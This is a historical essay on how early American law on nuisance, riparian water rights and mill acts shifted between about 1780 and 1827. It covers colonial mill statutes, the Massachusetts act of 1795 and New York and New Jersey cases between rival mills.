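# How Nineteenth-Century American Courts Reshaped Property Law to Favor Industrial Development

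## Property rights and water power around 1780

Between about 1795 and 1900, American courts and legislatures changed what a landowner could stop a neighbor from doing. In 1780, a farmer could usually sue for the loss if a smelter killed his crops or a dye-house fouled his stream, and he could sometimes get the cause removed. A century later, some judges would weigh a factory's worth before ordering it to stop, and an upstream mill could hold back a river within reasonable limits. In many states, a manufacturing company could keep a farmer's meadow flooded if it paid an amount set by a jury or a panel of commissioners. Historians still disagree over whether these changes subsidized industry at the expense of landowners and workers.

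The early disputes mostly concerned water mills, so following them takes some law and a little engineering.

### Where the rules came from

Judges made most of the rules. Much of English property law was common law, which is found in past court decisions rather than statutes. When a court settles a dispute and gives its reasons, the decision becomes a precedent that later courts must follow when the same point comes up again. William Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), the textbook from which many American lawyers learned the law, described judges as "living oracles" who swore to apply the known law rather than their private opinions. Blackstone allowed a judge to reject a decision that was flatly absurd or unjust, but the judge would then declare that the decision had never been law, rather than admit to changing the law. James Kent, in *Commentaries*, the American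 counterpart to Blackstone's book, stated the exception more mildly, writing that a decision binds later judges unless someone can show that the earlier court misunderstood or misapplied the law.

Under such a theory, judges have reason to present a new rule as an old one. They also have real freedom, because no two disputes have exactly the same facts and a court can always find that the earlier case concerned something else. Anyone who wants to know whether a nineteenth-century judge changed the law therefore has to check the earlier law rather than rely on the judge's account of it.

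The new American states kept this body of law when they broke with Britain. For example, New York's constitution of 1777, as reprinted by 50 Constitutions, continued the common law, the English statutes and the colony's own acts as they stood on April 19, 1775, the day the fighting began. The legislature could alter any of this law. In 1788 New York dropped the English statutes but kept the common law, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Revolution & The Emerging State*. State judges did not feel bound to adopt every English rule. In the Vermont case of *Martin v. Bigelow*, a dispute between two mills, the court set out what it took to be the English rule on streams and then refused to apply it because it thought the rule unsuited to local circumstances.

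### What a landowner could object to

The central idea was nuisance, meaning an activity on one person's land that interferes with a neighbor's use of theirs. The nuisance chapter of *Blackstone's Commentaries*, which the Virginia judge St. George Tucker published in an annotated American edition in 1803, gives a fair picture of what a lawyer of the time would have told a client. Keeping hogs so close to a neighbor's house that the stench made the air unwholesome was a nuisance, and so was setting up as a tanner or candle-maker among houses. Blackstone granted that these trades were lawful and necessary, but thought people should carry them on in remote places. He cited the maxim *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* ("use what is yours so as not to injure what is another's"), which lawyers shorten to *sic utere*. If smoke from a lead smelter killed the corn next door, the smelter's owner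 had to smelt elsewhere.

The amount of lead the smelter produced and the number of people it employed were irrelevant to that reasoning, but later courts would take such factors into account.

The law treated public nuisances differently. Someone who dug a ditch across a highway wronged everyone who used the road, and Blackstone explained that only the crown could prosecute, because it would be unfair to let every traveler sue separately. In America, the state took the crown's place. A traveler who fell into the ditch could still sue for that injury.

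The maxim had limits, some of them based on economic grounds. An owner who lost a fine view to a neighbor's new wall had no claim. An owner who lost daylight had one only if the windows were "ancient", which by the late eighteenth century meant about twenty years of uninterrupted light. A miller who lost customers to a new mill down the road had no claim, because such competition was likely to benefit the public. Lawyers call this *damnum absque injuria*, a real loss for which the law gives no remedy. Blackstone added that the new miller, though free to take the old one's customers, could not intercept his water.

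Eighteenth-century landowners did not have absolute control of their land, although Blackstone helped create that impression by calling property a "sole and despotic dominion". In *How Blackstone Became a Blackstonian*, Schorr (2009) found limits on ownership throughout the rest of the *Commentaries*. For example, neighbors could enter land to stop a nuisance, and owners could lose rights by leaving someone else's long use unchallenged. Landowners did have a strong claim against physical harm from neighboring land, and flooding was one of the clearest cases. In a note for Virginia readers, Tucker listed a mill that flooded another person's land as a nuisance that the state's law took particular care to guard against.

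### Stopping the harm, or being paid for it

A landowner with a good claim could do several things about it, and they were worth very different amounts.

The quickest remedy was to remove the nuisance in person. Blackstone allowed the injured party to enter the neighbor's land and pull down the offending wall, provided there was no riot, reasoning that some injuries cannot wait for the courts. An owner who did this gave up the right to sue. People used this remedy on streams, too. In *Martin v. Bigelow*, for example, a newer dam upstream interrupted the flow to the defendant's old sawmill, and he broke the dam's waste gate to bring the water back down.

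An ordinary lawsuit gave the property owner damages, an award of money for harm already done, but did not remove the nuisance. Paying damages did not entitle the defendant to continue, since the law counted each day the nuisance continued as a new one. The owner could sue again, and Blackstone expected juries to punish a defendant who carried on after losing once. Two older forms of action led to an order to remove the nuisance, though by Blackstone's time litigants had mostly abandoned them for the simpler suit for money.

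The last possibility was an injunction, a court order to stop the nuisance. In England, injunctions came from the courts of equity, which were separate from the common-law courts, and several American states kept this division. Industry would later fear this remedy most, but judges seldom granted it in the early period. Robert Eden, in *A Treatise on the Law of Injunctions* (1821), called the power to stop nuisances undoubted but "not very frequently exercised", and based it on the threat of irreparable damage. A landowner around 1780 therefore had a right to be free of the nuisance, but enforced it mostly by suing repeatedly or by removing the nuisance himself.

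Since the 1970s, lawyers have used the terms "property rule" and "liability rule" for two ways of protecting an owner. A property rule bars others from interfering without the owner's consent, while a liability rule lets them interfere if they pay damages set by a court. If a meadow is worth $200 to a farmer and a miller would gain $1,000 by flooding it, a property rule lets the farmer refuse or sell consent for between $200 and $1,000. A liability rule lets the miller flood the meadow and pay $200. The dam probably gets built either way, but the farmer can bargain for a share of the $800 difference only under a property rule. If the farmer would not have sold even for $1,200, perhaps because the family house stands there, the land stays dry under a property rule, but under a liability rule the miller can still flood it by paying what a jury awards.

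There is still a reasonable argument for the liability rule. If a mill pond would cover the land of twenty farmers and each must consent, any one of them can block it or demand most of the profit, and a mill that everybody in the district wants may never be built. Colonial legislatures had already accepted something like this argument in the mill acts, which let the owner of a mill dam flood other people's land if he paid assessed damages.

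### What a dam does to the neighbors

Water mills get their power from falling weight. A cubic foot of water weighs about 62.4 pounds, and one horsepower is 550 foot-pounds of work per second. Dividing 550 by 62.4 gives 8.8, hence the working formula:

gross horsepower = flow in cubic feet per second × fall in feet ÷ 8.8

"Gross" means before losses in the wheel and gearing, which in a crude mill were large.

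If a stream carries 50 cubic feet per second and a dam gives it a fall of 10 feet, the formula yields about 57 gross horsepower. The miller cannot increase the stream's flow, so the obvious way to get more power is to raise the dam. Adding two feet increases the fall to 12 feet and the power to about 68 horsepower, a gain of one fifth for a modest amount of timber and stone.

Raising a mill dam can damage other people's property upstream. A pond's surface is nearly level, so the pond extends upstream until it meets the rising streambed. On a stream that falls 4 feet in a mile, a dam 2 feet higher backs the water up another half mile. If that half mile is hay meadow, whoever farms it loses the hay. If another mill stands where the old pond ended, its wheel must discharge into 2 feet of standing water. If that mill also had a fall of 10 feet, it loses one fifth of its power, the same amount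 the lower mill gains.

Owners downstream complain instead that the water arrives at the wrong time, though they receive the same total amount, less a little evaporation. If a stream carries 50 cubic feet per second and the miller shuts the gates for twelve hours at night, the pond stores 2.16 million cubic feet, or roughly a foot of depth over 50 acres. By day the miller can then run 100 cubic feet per second through the wheels and get nearly double the power. The streambed at the mill below is empty all night and carries twice the usual flow all day. If that mill's wheel can only take 50 cubic feet per second, half of the water goes over its dam unused.

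Few mills of 1780 were anything like this large. Eves, in *Preindustrial Mills in New England and New York*, describes thousands of small country mills that ground grain, sawed logs or beat homespun cloth to thicken it. A typical one had a single wheel and perhaps a hired hand. Many millers took their pay as a share of the flour or boards. Their dams stood about 10 to 15 feet high and usually crossed brooks, because large rivers cost too much to dam. One Maine mill had a pond of only about 3 acres. If a miller drew such a pond down by a foot, a stream carrying 50 cubic feet per second would refill it in about three quarters of an hour, while a brook carrying 5 would take more than seven hours.

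Small mills on small streams could therefore do each other real harm, and they stood close together. Johnson's Creek in Massachusetts, about 3 miles long, powered five gristmills and four sawmills in 1820. Eves also found that most Maine millers built extra dams upstream to store water, often by flooding bogs or raising lake levels. But the people harmed generally brought their own grain to the mill, which may have made the harm easier to tolerate. A factory spinning cotton for distant customers had less to offer the farmer upstream.

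### Who was entitled to the stream

Lawyers around 1780 agreed that a riparian owner, someone who owned land along a river or stream, had some right to the water, but they described that right in three different ways.

Under the natural-flow rule, each riparian owner could insist that the stream arrive undiminished and unaltered. The right came with the land, so an owner who had never built a mill had the same right as any other. *Water Rights Based on State Law* (Waters and Spitzig, 2018) describes the strict form of the rule, which allowed an owner to stop a material change in the flow without proving actual injury.

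Under prior use, a right to water comes from using it rather than from owning land, and whoever first puts the water to work may keep doing so against later comers. Scott and Coustalin (1995) describe such a system in *The Evolution of Water Rights*. The earliest user has the strongest right, and each right covers a particular kind and quantity of use and lasts only as long as that use does.

Under the doctrine of prescription, a person who openly uses something for a long fixed period, often twenty years, gains a right to keep using it, even if the use was wrongful at first. In 1780, a meadow's owner probably could not force a miller to lower a dam that had flooded the meadow since 1755.

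A hypothetical dispute shows how much these rules differ. In 1760 Ames builds the first mill on a brook and holds back the water each night. Burt farms downstream and has no mill. Burt can object at once under the strict natural-flow rule, but not under prior use, because Burt has not put the water to use. In 1770 Burt builds a mill and finds the brook dry every morning. Natural flow still favors Burt, but prior use now plainly favors Ames. If Burt waits until 1781 to sue, Ames probably wins by prescription, whichever of the other two rules the court prefers.

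Neither natural flow nor prior use would work as a rule on a crowded stream if judges applied it literally. Every working dam delays the water, so a strict right to natural flow would let the lowest owner block every mill upstream. Under a strict rule of prior use, the first person to build on a small brook could control all of it and spoil every mill site up to the source, as the Vermont court complained in *Martin v. Bigelow*. Nine mills could hardly have shared Johnson's Creek unless their owners either tolerated considerable interference from one another or had reached some agreement.

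It is hard to tell whether the English rule that the states had inherited was natural flow or prior occupancy, because Blackstone seems to support both. His chapter on nuisance makes it a wrong to stop or divert water that customarily runs to another person's meadow or mill, which sounds like natural flow. But an earlier passage, which Judge Harper quoted in the South Carolina case of *Omelvany v. Jaggers* (1835), allows a person to build a mill on an unoccupied stream and detain the water, so long as this does not hurt a neighbor's earlier mill or meadow. The neighbor, Blackstone wrote, has "by his prior occupancy, acquired a property in the current". The nuisance passage does not settle the question, since it also protects somebody who is already using the water.

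American judges noticed that English authorities conflicted on prior use. Judge Harper dismissed the English statements in its favor as dicta, remarks not needed to decide the case. In 1834 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania called it well established that being the first to use the water gave no privilege, but conceded that respectable authorities, including Blackstone, lent the opposite view some support. The Vermont court read English law as a mixture in which every owner along the stream had a right to the water, but only an owner who had already put it to use could suffer damage.

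Modern scholars also disagree about which rule English law followed. The treatise *Water Rights Systems Pertaining to Watercourses* traces the debate from Samuel Wiel, who argued in 1919 that English courts accepted Blackstone's rule of prior use as late as 1831. He held that equal rights for all riparian owners was a French doctrine that reached England through the American jurists Kent and Joseph Story. Writers repeated this for decades. In 1955 a Texas judge, Will Wilson, pointed out that Story had cited only common-law sources, and in 1960 Arthur Maass and Hiller Zobel attacked the whole thesis. Scott and Coustalin side partly with Wiel. They think that English law alternated between rights based on land and rights based on use, that use-based rights prevailed from the early seventeenth century, and that crowding on the rivers during the industrial revolution brought back the land-based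 rule. Waters and Spitzig write both that England had followed natural flow and that English common law offered no clear theory of riparian rights.

Around 1780, judges probably had little reason to choose among natural flow, prior use and prescription as the basis for water rights. The cases that reached court tended to involve an old mill and a new obstruction, and the old mill would win under any of the three. But any claim that American courts later changed the law depends heavily on which rule they started from. If they started from natural flow, a judge who let an upstream factory hold back a river took something from every owner below it, whereas if they started from prior use, he took something only from the old mills, and a downstream farmer who had never built a water wheel lost nothing that the law had protected.

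## The colonial mill acts and the Massachusetts act of 1795

Legislatures, rather than courts, first weakened the landowner's right to keep a neighbor's water off his land. They did so mainly for gristmills, before anyone in America was spinning cotton by water power. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Head v. Amoskeag Mfg. Co.* (1885) lists seven colonies that let a mill builder take or flood other people's land before independence: Virginia, Maryland, Delaware, North Carolina, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Rhode Island.

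New settlements needed mills to grind grain and saw lumber. *The Law of Water Privileges*, an unsigned 1829 review in the *American Jurist*, explains that land was cheap and mills were vital to a scattered population, so some communities gave builders a site from the common land or excused them from taxes. Some mill ponds flooded forest whose owners were unknown. According to Penn State's *Laws Regarding Watermills*, colonists often built a mill before a church. In Europe, where mills generally belonged to lords, churches or towns, there is no known medieval law of this kind.

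The mill acts were probably more a convenience than a necessity. Connecticut, also a farming colony, had none until 1864, and its statutes treated a harmful dam as a nuisance.

### Taking the mill site in Virginia and Maryland

The earliest acts dealt with the ground under the dam rather than the land under the pond. A dam needs two banks, so a builder who owned only one needed the cooperation of the neighbor opposite. In 1667 Virginia's assembly complained of the "perverseness" of people who would neither build a mill nor let anyone else build one. Its act, reproduced by Linguistic DNA, a research project on early English printed texts, let the builder ask the county court for one acre on the far bank. Two commissioners valued the acre and handed it over once he paid. They could not give him a house or an orchard, and if he later deserted the mill, the old owner could recover the land by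 returning the money. The assembly offered two acres on similar terms for a church or a courthouse.

Maryland went further two years later. Its act of 1669, printed in the Maryland State Archives' *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly, April 1666-June 1676*, did not require a would-be miller to own any land on the stream. He bought a writ from the Chancery court, and the sheriff assembled twelve men to report who owned the site, its yearly value and the damage a mill would do there. The owner then had the first chance to build, if he gave a bond of 50,000 pounds of tobacco to start within twelve months and finish within another twelve. If he refused, the colony's proprietor, Lord Baltimore, could lease ten acres on each side of the stream for up to eighty years to the applicant, who had to give the same bond.

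The owner received a yearly rent based on the land's value before any improvement. If a site was worth ten shillings a year as woodland, he got ten shillings a year for as long as the lease ran, however much the mill earned. He could share in the profit only by building the mill himself.

The Maryland Assembly's *An Act for the Encouragement… to build Watermills* (1704) kept this scheme and gave fuller reasons for it. The assembly said that farmers were growing too little wheat and barley because they lacked mills, while the best sites belonged to minors, to people who could not afford to build, or to owners who were "willfully obstinate". This account gives the mill builders' side, and they would have considered an owner obstinate whether he was holding out for a better price or simply wanted to keep his land.

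Maryland, too, extended the power beyond mills that ground food. A court opinion in the Maryland State Archives cites another act that let the builder of a forge obtain up to 100 acres by a similar writ.

### What millers owed in return

Legislatures limited the miller's toll, the share of the grain he kept as pay. Maryland's act of 1704 allowed one sixth of a customer's corn and one eighth of the wheat. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act concerning Water Mills* (1748) allowed one eighth of any grain, and the Maine State Legislature's *An Act for the support and regulation of Mills* (1821) allowed one sixteenth.

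Virginia's millers also had to grind well, take customers in the order they came and use officially sealed measures. A miller who ground badly, out of turn or for too much toll owed the customer fifteen shillings. If the miller was a slave or an imported servant, he received thirty lashes for a first offense and forty for a second, and his master had to pay only from the third offense.

These duties suited country gristmills, which depended on local customers, better than merchant mills, which ground grain for trade. In *Property Rights, Costs, and Welfare*, the legal scholar Hart (1998) found that Delaware households complained that merchant mills were not serving them, and the legislature compelled the mills to offer the services of a country gristmill, even at great cost. Hart calls Delaware's mill acts highly redistributive. The legislature repealed them in 1773, but he thinks it was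 worried about too many mills crowding the streams and did not object in principle to taking land for mills.

Mill owners' most expensive duty was to let fish past their dams. Shad, salmon and other species swam upriver to spawn, and dams blocked them. The common law was little help, since a mill dam that happened to block fish on a non-navigable stream was not a public nuisance, so legislatures intervened. Hart (2004), in *Fish, Dams, and James Madison*, counted nine states in 1791 with laws requiring dam owners to let fish through, and thirteen by 1800. Rhode Island's law of 1735 required an opening from April 21 to June 1. In 1772 Virginia specified a planked ramp ten feet wide and four times as long as it was high, with resting basins every eight feet.

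A Connecticut law of 1793 required dams to have a gap twelve feet wide that reached to within six inches of the riverbed. On a stream carrying 50 cubic feet per second, a gap that size would drain the pond and stop the mill for as long as it stayed open.

Owners of existing dams had to comply as well. One Virginia act of 1761 gave them nine months to make an opening, and another ordered a mill owner on the Rockfish River to pull down his dam. Virginians upstream had petitioned for such laws, and some stressed that poorer families lived mainly on the fish. But legislatures also sided with the mills at times. In 1778 Virginia repealed its rule for the Rapidan River because few fish were left to protect, and in 1798 Georgia exempted certain mills on the ground that flour mattered more to the community than fish.

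Hart argues more broadly that Americans of the 1790s would not have regarded modern habitat protection as a taking of property. His evidence also shows that legislatures limited mill owners' property rights as readily as farmers'. The burden on mill owners was probably lighter in practice than the statutes suggest, because many disobeyed. One petition of 1776 accused millers of building their ramps "by art and cunning" so that they did not work.

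### Assessing the damage before or after the flood

Virginia's act of 1748 dealt with flooding as well as the mill site. Under the older law, given as it stood in 1720 in *An Act for Encouragement of Building Water Mills*, two commissioners valued the acre for the mill. Under the 1748 act, twelve local freeholders also inspected the surrounding land that the pond might cover and valued the damage to every owner. Even a builder who owned both banks had to petition the court first. He had a year to begin and three years to finish, and he had to keep the mill in repair "for publick Use" or lose the acre.

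Massachusetts had taken a different route in 1714. Its legislature explained that mills useful to their towns had sometimes flooded "some small quantity of lands or meadows" belonging to others, and that lawsuits had followed. The act let the mill owner keep the pond but required him to pay the landowner a yearly sum set by a jury. In *Burnham v. Story* (1862), a dispute over a demolished dam, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court confirmed that the act had covered existing mills as well as new ones. It held that the people who destroyed the dam had no right to do so and should have claimed damages under the mill acts. The 1714 act thus replaced a farmer's rights to sue repeatedly or break the dam with a claim to annual payment.

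The two procedures differed in more than timing:

| | Virginia, 1748 | Massachusetts, 1795 |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes to court | The builder, before building | The flooded owner, afterward |
| Power to refuse the mill | The county court has it | Nobody has it, though a jury can limit the flooding |
| Houses and orchards | The builder cannot take them | No special protection |
| Payment | One sum in advance | A sum every year |
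| Other lawsuits | Anyone the mill injures may still sue | The verdict bars them for the same damage |

An owner who was absent, poor or ignorant of the law fared much better in Virginia, where the jury looked at his land whether or not he complained, than in Massachusetts, where he got nothing until he went to court. A practical advantage of the Massachusetts procedure was that the jury could go and see how far a pond had spread, so nobody had to predict it.

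New Hampshire largely copied the Massachusetts act in 1718 and kept it until 1792. Rhode Island originally made the builder of a gristmill apply for a jury first, but in 1798 it too let him flood the land and pay later.

### The act of 1795, section by section

The Massachusetts legislature's *An Act for the Support and Regulation of Mills* substantially re-enacted the law of 1714. Later judges cite it variously as the act of 1795 or 1796. According to its preamble, "doubts and disputes" should not discourage people from building mills to serve the inhabitants.

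Section 1 allowed anyone who had built a water mill, or who built one in the future, to keep up a "suitable head of water" even if it flooded other people's land, as long as the mill needed it. The mill had to stand on the builder's own land or on land whose owner had legally consented. A farmer upstream could therefore refuse to have a mill on his land but could no longer refuse the flooding, though he kept title to the ground under the pond. The section applied to "any water Mill" and did not require the mill to grind for the public, which later allowed textile companies to use the act.

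Under section 2, the flooded owner complained to the county's Court of Common Pleas, which ordered the sheriff to summon a jury of twelve. The jurors appraised the yearly damage and decided how far the flooding was necessary. Flooding beyond what the mill needed presumably fell outside the permission in section 1, so the owner could still contest the height of the water. But once the court accepted and recorded it, the verdict barred any other action for the same damage, and the miller could keep flooding the land as long as he paid the yearly damages.

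Under section 3, the yearly sum stood until either side filed a new complaint and persuaded another jury to raise or lower it. The right to payment passed to the landowner's heirs and to anyone who bought the land, and they could sue for it as an ordinary debt. The winner recovered full legal costs even if the damages came to less than four pounds, which made it worthwhile to file a complaint over a small meadow.

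Suppose a meadow worth $200 yields $12 worth of hay a year after expenses, and the miller's pond covers it all year. At 6 percent interest, a jury award of $12 a year is worth $200. On paper the farmer is no worse off than under Virginia's rule, and he can ask for more if the price of hay rises. But he has no lump sum to buy another meadow, and he may have to sue if the miller stops paying. *The Law of Water Privileges* criticized compensation in "annual pittances" and reported that the Massachusetts legislature had rejected a proposal to let the landowner demand the full value of the land instead. It also claimed that juries tended to value land as it stood, ignoring what the owner might have done with it.

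Section 4 gave the flooded owner his best protection. The jury had to state for what part of the year the land ought not to be flooded, considering "the public convenience and the circumstances of the case". The act gave the miller no authority to flood the land during those months, so the owner then had something close to his old right to refuse. If the jury kept the $12 meadow dry from May to September, the farmer could still cut most of his hay, and his damages would be smaller. A country gristmill could probably bear a summer stoppage better than a factory that had to pay its workers all year.

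Sections 5 to 7 dealt with mills that had several owners, which Massachusetts had regulated since 1709. If one owner refused to pay for repairs, the majority could go ahead and recover his share from the mill's profits, so here too one unwilling owner could not stop a mill.

Maine belonged to Massachusetts until 1820, and its statute of 1821 repeats the first section of the Massachusetts act word for word and gives more detail on the procedure. The jurors came from the three nearest towns if the county had that many, so some of them were probably the mill's customers. If the mill owner denied that the complainant owned the land, or claimed a right to flood it without payment, an ordinary trial settled that point first. The landowner could ask the court to make the mill owner give security for future payments. A mill owner who refused lost the act's protection, and the landowner could sue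 as if the act had never passed.

Conditions in Massachusetts changed considerably between the mill acts of 1714 and 1795. In *Brown v. De Normandie* (1924), the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine observed that in 1714 land was worth little compared with a pioneer mill, and that nobody expected several mills on one stream. *The Law of Water Privileges* argued that by 1796 public necessity no longer justified the law, because the forests had been cleared and mills were plentiful. Portraying the act as outdated served the article's case for repealing it for future mills, but its point that mills had become plentiful was sound.

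It gave the example of two neighbors with a waterfall near their boundary that could drive only one mill. At common law, only the upper owner could use the fall, because the lower owner could not dam it without flooding the upper owner's land. The mill act let either of them build, so the site went to whoever occupied it first. A turning lathe could shut out a large factory that took longer to finish. An upper owner who was a minor or short of money could lose the value of his waterpower before he was able to use it, though he would receive yearly damages for the flooded ground. The act did not specify whether a site counted as occupied when the first stone was laid in the stream or only once the mill was running.

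## River disputes between mills, 1795 to 1827

The mill acts set what a dam owner had to pay a flooded farmer, but they did not clearly cover disputes between mills on the same stream. Judges decided those disputes under the common law, and their decisions changed between 1795 and 1827. At first, a mill owner could usually sue anyone upstream who diverted the water, and in New Jersey he did not need to show a loss. By 1827, courts in New York and Vermont let a newer mill upstream hold back the water for its own needs. The owner of the older mill downstream received nothing for the delay unless the newer mill wasted the water or took an unreasonable share.

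### The natural channel and the first dam

In *Perkins v. Dow* (1793), the Supreme Court of Connecticut protected a mill owner against a farmer. A stream ran through Dow's valuable meadow to Perkins's mill below. Dow dammed the stream and cut small ditches to spread the water over his grass. Some of it drained back into the streambed above the mill, but most ran off into low ground and never returned. The jury found for Dow. The judges rejected that verdict and explained the law, and the jury then awarded Perkins £15. Under the judges' rule, Dow could use the stream for his kitchen, cattle and meadow, but he had to let the surplus flow on to Perkins in the natural channel, which they thought he could easily have done.

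Connecticut judges had applied the same rule in *Howard v. Mason* (1783), with a different result. Howard's gristmill had been in use for more than seventy years when Mason cut a ditch nearly a mile upstream. The ditch spread most of the water from one of the mill's feeder streams over Mason's land, which soaked it up. A jury found for Howard, but the court refused to enter judgment for him. It held that Mason could reduce the flow to enrich his soil, as long as he did so prudently and passed on the surplus. The case counts against the view that American law started from a strict natural-flow rule, because it let a farmer take water from a long-established mill without compensation.

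The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Merritt v. Parker* (1795) gave the owner of an existing mill much stronger protection. Parker had dammed a branch of Rancocas Creek by about 1780 to power a sawmill. Around 1792 his upstream neighbor, Merritt, cut a trench from Parker's pond to a small brook on his own farm and used the extra water to drive his own sawmill. The brook crossed a neck of Parker's land and joined the creek below Parker's mill, so the diverted water never reached Parker's wheel. Parker blocked the brook there, the water backed up and stopped Merritt's mill, and Merritt sued.

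Merritt's witnesses swore that the creek had enough water for both mills. Chief Justice Kinsey said that if this was true, he would have been happy to see the neighbors compromise. But he told the jury that it did not matter whether Merritt's trench had harmed Parker or benefited him. Parker had "acquired a property in" the water by paying to dam it, and nobody could draw it off without sharing that cost. Merritt also could not send extra water across Parker's land without permission. The jury found for Parker. In modern terms, Kinsey protected him with a property rule, since Merritt could get the water only by buying Parker's consent.

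Kinsey said that water must run in its natural channel for the benefit of every owner along it, and also that the first person to dam it owned what the dam held. Both theories favored Parker, so the court did not have to choose between them.

The New York Supreme Court seemed to take a similar view in *Sackrider v. Beers* (1813), an unsigned opinion only a few sentences long. It held the owners of an upstream dam liable for diverting water from its natural course, away from a mill below. The upstream owners could build a mill, but they had to construct their dam and use the water without injuring their neighbors. The court cited only one authority, a page of its 1805 decision in *Palmer v. Mulligan*, and that page comes from Chief Justice James Kent's dissent.

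### Palmer v. Mulligan

*Palmer v. Mulligan*, which the New York Supreme Court decided in 1805, concerned logs more than water. Beriah Palmer and his partners owned a gristmill and a sawmill on the Hudson at Stillwater, where they and earlier owners had run mills for more than thirty years. In the late 1790s Amos Mulligan and others built a dam and mills about 200 yards upstream. Both sides' dams were wings running diagonally into the river. The new one stood in the channel that had carried logs down to Palmer's mill, and it pushed the current farther out and sped it up.

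Palmer's men could once bring in 100 to 150 logs at a time, but now they could bring in only about 25. One witness thought Palmer had lost as many as 400 logs in four years, worth £35 to £40 per hundred. At New York's customary rate of eight shillings to the dollar, that comes to roughly $90 to $100 a year, the same figure Kent quoted as one witness's estimate of the damage.

Rubbish from the upper mill caused a separate loss. A former sawyer at Palmer's mill testified that he could never saw for twenty-four hours without stopping to clear it, and he valued the lost time at eight shillings a day. The summary printed with the case, in OpenJurist's *3 Cai. Cas*, gives the loss from rubbish as about $250 a year, which would be 250 working days at the sawyer's rate. If both witnesses were right, Palmer was losing nearly $350 a year. But some of Palmer's own witnesses thought the amount of rubbish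 had not increased, and the upper dam may have caught some of what the river itself carried down.

The jury found for Mulligan. Palmer asked for a new trial, but the judges voted three to two to let the verdict stand. The three judges in the majority did not agree on a reason. Ambrose Spencer and Brockholst Livingston wrote separate opinions, and Daniel Tompkins concurred only in the result.

Spencer argued that Palmer lost whichever way the court classified the Hudson. If the river was a public highway, both dams obstructed it illegally, and Spencer doubted that Palmer could complain about one illegal dam harming another. If the river belonged to the owners of its banks, Mulligan had acted lawfully, had not diverted the water, and had caused only slight harm. Spencer called this *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a remedy, and compared it to losing customers to a new mill.

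Spencer's comparison is the weak point of his opinion. Blackstone's rule about lost customers did not let a new miller intercept an existing miller's water, yet Spencer applied it to a physical interference with the river. Palmer complained that Mulligan's dam kept logs from reaching his saw, not that Mulligan sawed boards more cheaply.

Livingston gave a fuller economic argument. He accepted the *sic utere* maxim against injuring neighbors, but wanted to limit it to "manifest and serious damage" where the defendant very clearly had no right to act as he did. He argued that almost any new dam would cause some trouble to an older one nearby. If every small inconvenience counted, whoever built first would control the river for some distance beyond his own land, and the public would lose the benefit of "competition and rivalry". Livingston thought Palmer had shown little more than that he had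 to bring his logs a slightly longer way round. He also thought each case should depend on its own circumstances and that the court should set as few precedents as possible.

Smith Thompson, dissenting, relied on prescription. Palmer and his predecessors had used the river in the same way for about forty years, twice the period English courts required, while Mulligan had been there for ten years at most. Neither Spencer nor Livingston answered this argument. Thompson agreed that the law should ignore trifling harm, but he thought the loss of logs and sawing time was real and permanent.

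Kent did not think that Palmer needed forty years, or any period, of prior use, because the right to the river's natural course came with the land. He accepted that some losses were unavoidable when one dam stood above another, such as a little evaporation or an occasional change in the speed of the current, and that an owner had to bear these without payment. But Mulligan had permanently turned the main current, and had not tried to show that he needed to do so to run a mill there. Kent therefore assumed that Mulligan could alter his dam and keep his mill. Kent left open what the result would have been if Mulligan had proved the harm unavoidable.

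Kent's approach answers much of Livingston's worry about monopoly, because a second mill could open near the first if its owner designed the dam with some care. The two judges differed mainly over the burden of proof. Livingston would have made the older mill's owner prove serious damage. Kent expected the newcomer to show that he could not have avoided the harm, once the older mill's owner had shown a material injury.

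The legal scholar Rose (1994) points out in *Property and Persuasion* that all four written opinions allowed an upstream owner to cause some harm without paying. The New York judges disagreed about how much harm was too much, and a bare majority let stand a verdict that gave Palmer nothing for a loss of at least $90 a year. Ten years earlier in New Jersey, Kinsey had told a jury not to consider harm at all.

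### Paying nothing for delay

*Palmer* left some doubt about New York law, particularly after the court quoted Kent's dissent as law in *Sackrider*. The court issued a single opinion in *Platt v. Johnson & Root* (1818), a case entirely about delayed water.

Platt built a sawmill on Cincinnatus Creek in 1797 and later added gristmills. In 1809 the owners of a farm about 330 yards upstream built a dam and a fulling mill, which beat woolen cloth to thicken it, and in 1812 they added a carding machine, which combed wool for spinning. Johnson and Root bought these works around 1815. They needed more water than Platt did, so in dry weather they shut their gates until the pond filled. During the drought of 1816 they once kept the gates shut for nearly three days. Platt's mill stood idle, and at such times his customers took their grain elsewhere. A jury awarded him $25, subject to the judges' opinion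 on the law, but the judges ruled for Johnson and Root.

Platt may have lost less than this suggests. In a dry season the creek's ordinary flow let his gristmill grind 10 to 20 bushels a day, so a three-day stoppage kept him from grinding 30 to 60 bushels. When the upper gates opened and gave him a full head of water, he could grind 60 or 70 bushels in a day. He might have lost very little if his dam could catch the released water and his customers were willing to wait. There was evidence that he could alter the dam to save the water.

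But the opinion did not depend on this calculation. Thompson, who had dissented in *Palmer* and was now chief justice, said that Platt could win only if building the first mill gave him control of the whole stream above it. He called such a rule "dangerous and pernicious". In his view, every owner had an equal right to use the water, and one owner's use did not infringe another's right even if it made the water less valuable to the other. He said he had supported the older mill in *Palmer* because of its forty years of use. Platt had been there for only twelve years when the upper dam was built, which was too short a time to gain a right by prescription.

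Thompson also changed what a mill owner had to show. The judges in *Palmer* had mostly argued about how badly the lower mill suffered, but in *Platt* Thompson looked at how the upper mill used the water. He found that Johnson and Root had not diverted it, wasted it or held it longer than was "reasonable and necessary for their own machinery". Taken literally, this standard favors whoever installs the larger machine, since a mill that needs more water can hold it longer. Although Platt had been there first, he got nothing for his idle days, whereas a Massachusetts farmer with a flooded meadow was entitled to a yearly payment under the mill act.

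Two years later the court limited this rule. The plaintiffs in *Merritt v. Brinkerhoff* (1820) ran flour mills downstream from works that needed twice as much water. In 1815 and 1816, both drought years, the upper owners shut their gates for several hours at a time and then released the water in torrents. The flour millers' dam could hold only a small part of it, and the rest went to waste. The court upheld a jury's award of damages. Justice Woodworth wrote that the owners of the lower mills were entitled to a "fair participation" in the stream, even if this reduced the profits of the upper works. They could not demand damages for trivial losses, which anyone who built a mill had to expect.

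After these two cases, a New York mill owner could not stop a newcomer from building upstream merely because his own mill was older. He could recover damages if he persuaded a jury that the newcomer had used the water unreasonably. The award in *Brinkerhoff* was less than half the damages the millers had proved, and the court thought it proper for the jury to allow for the drought.

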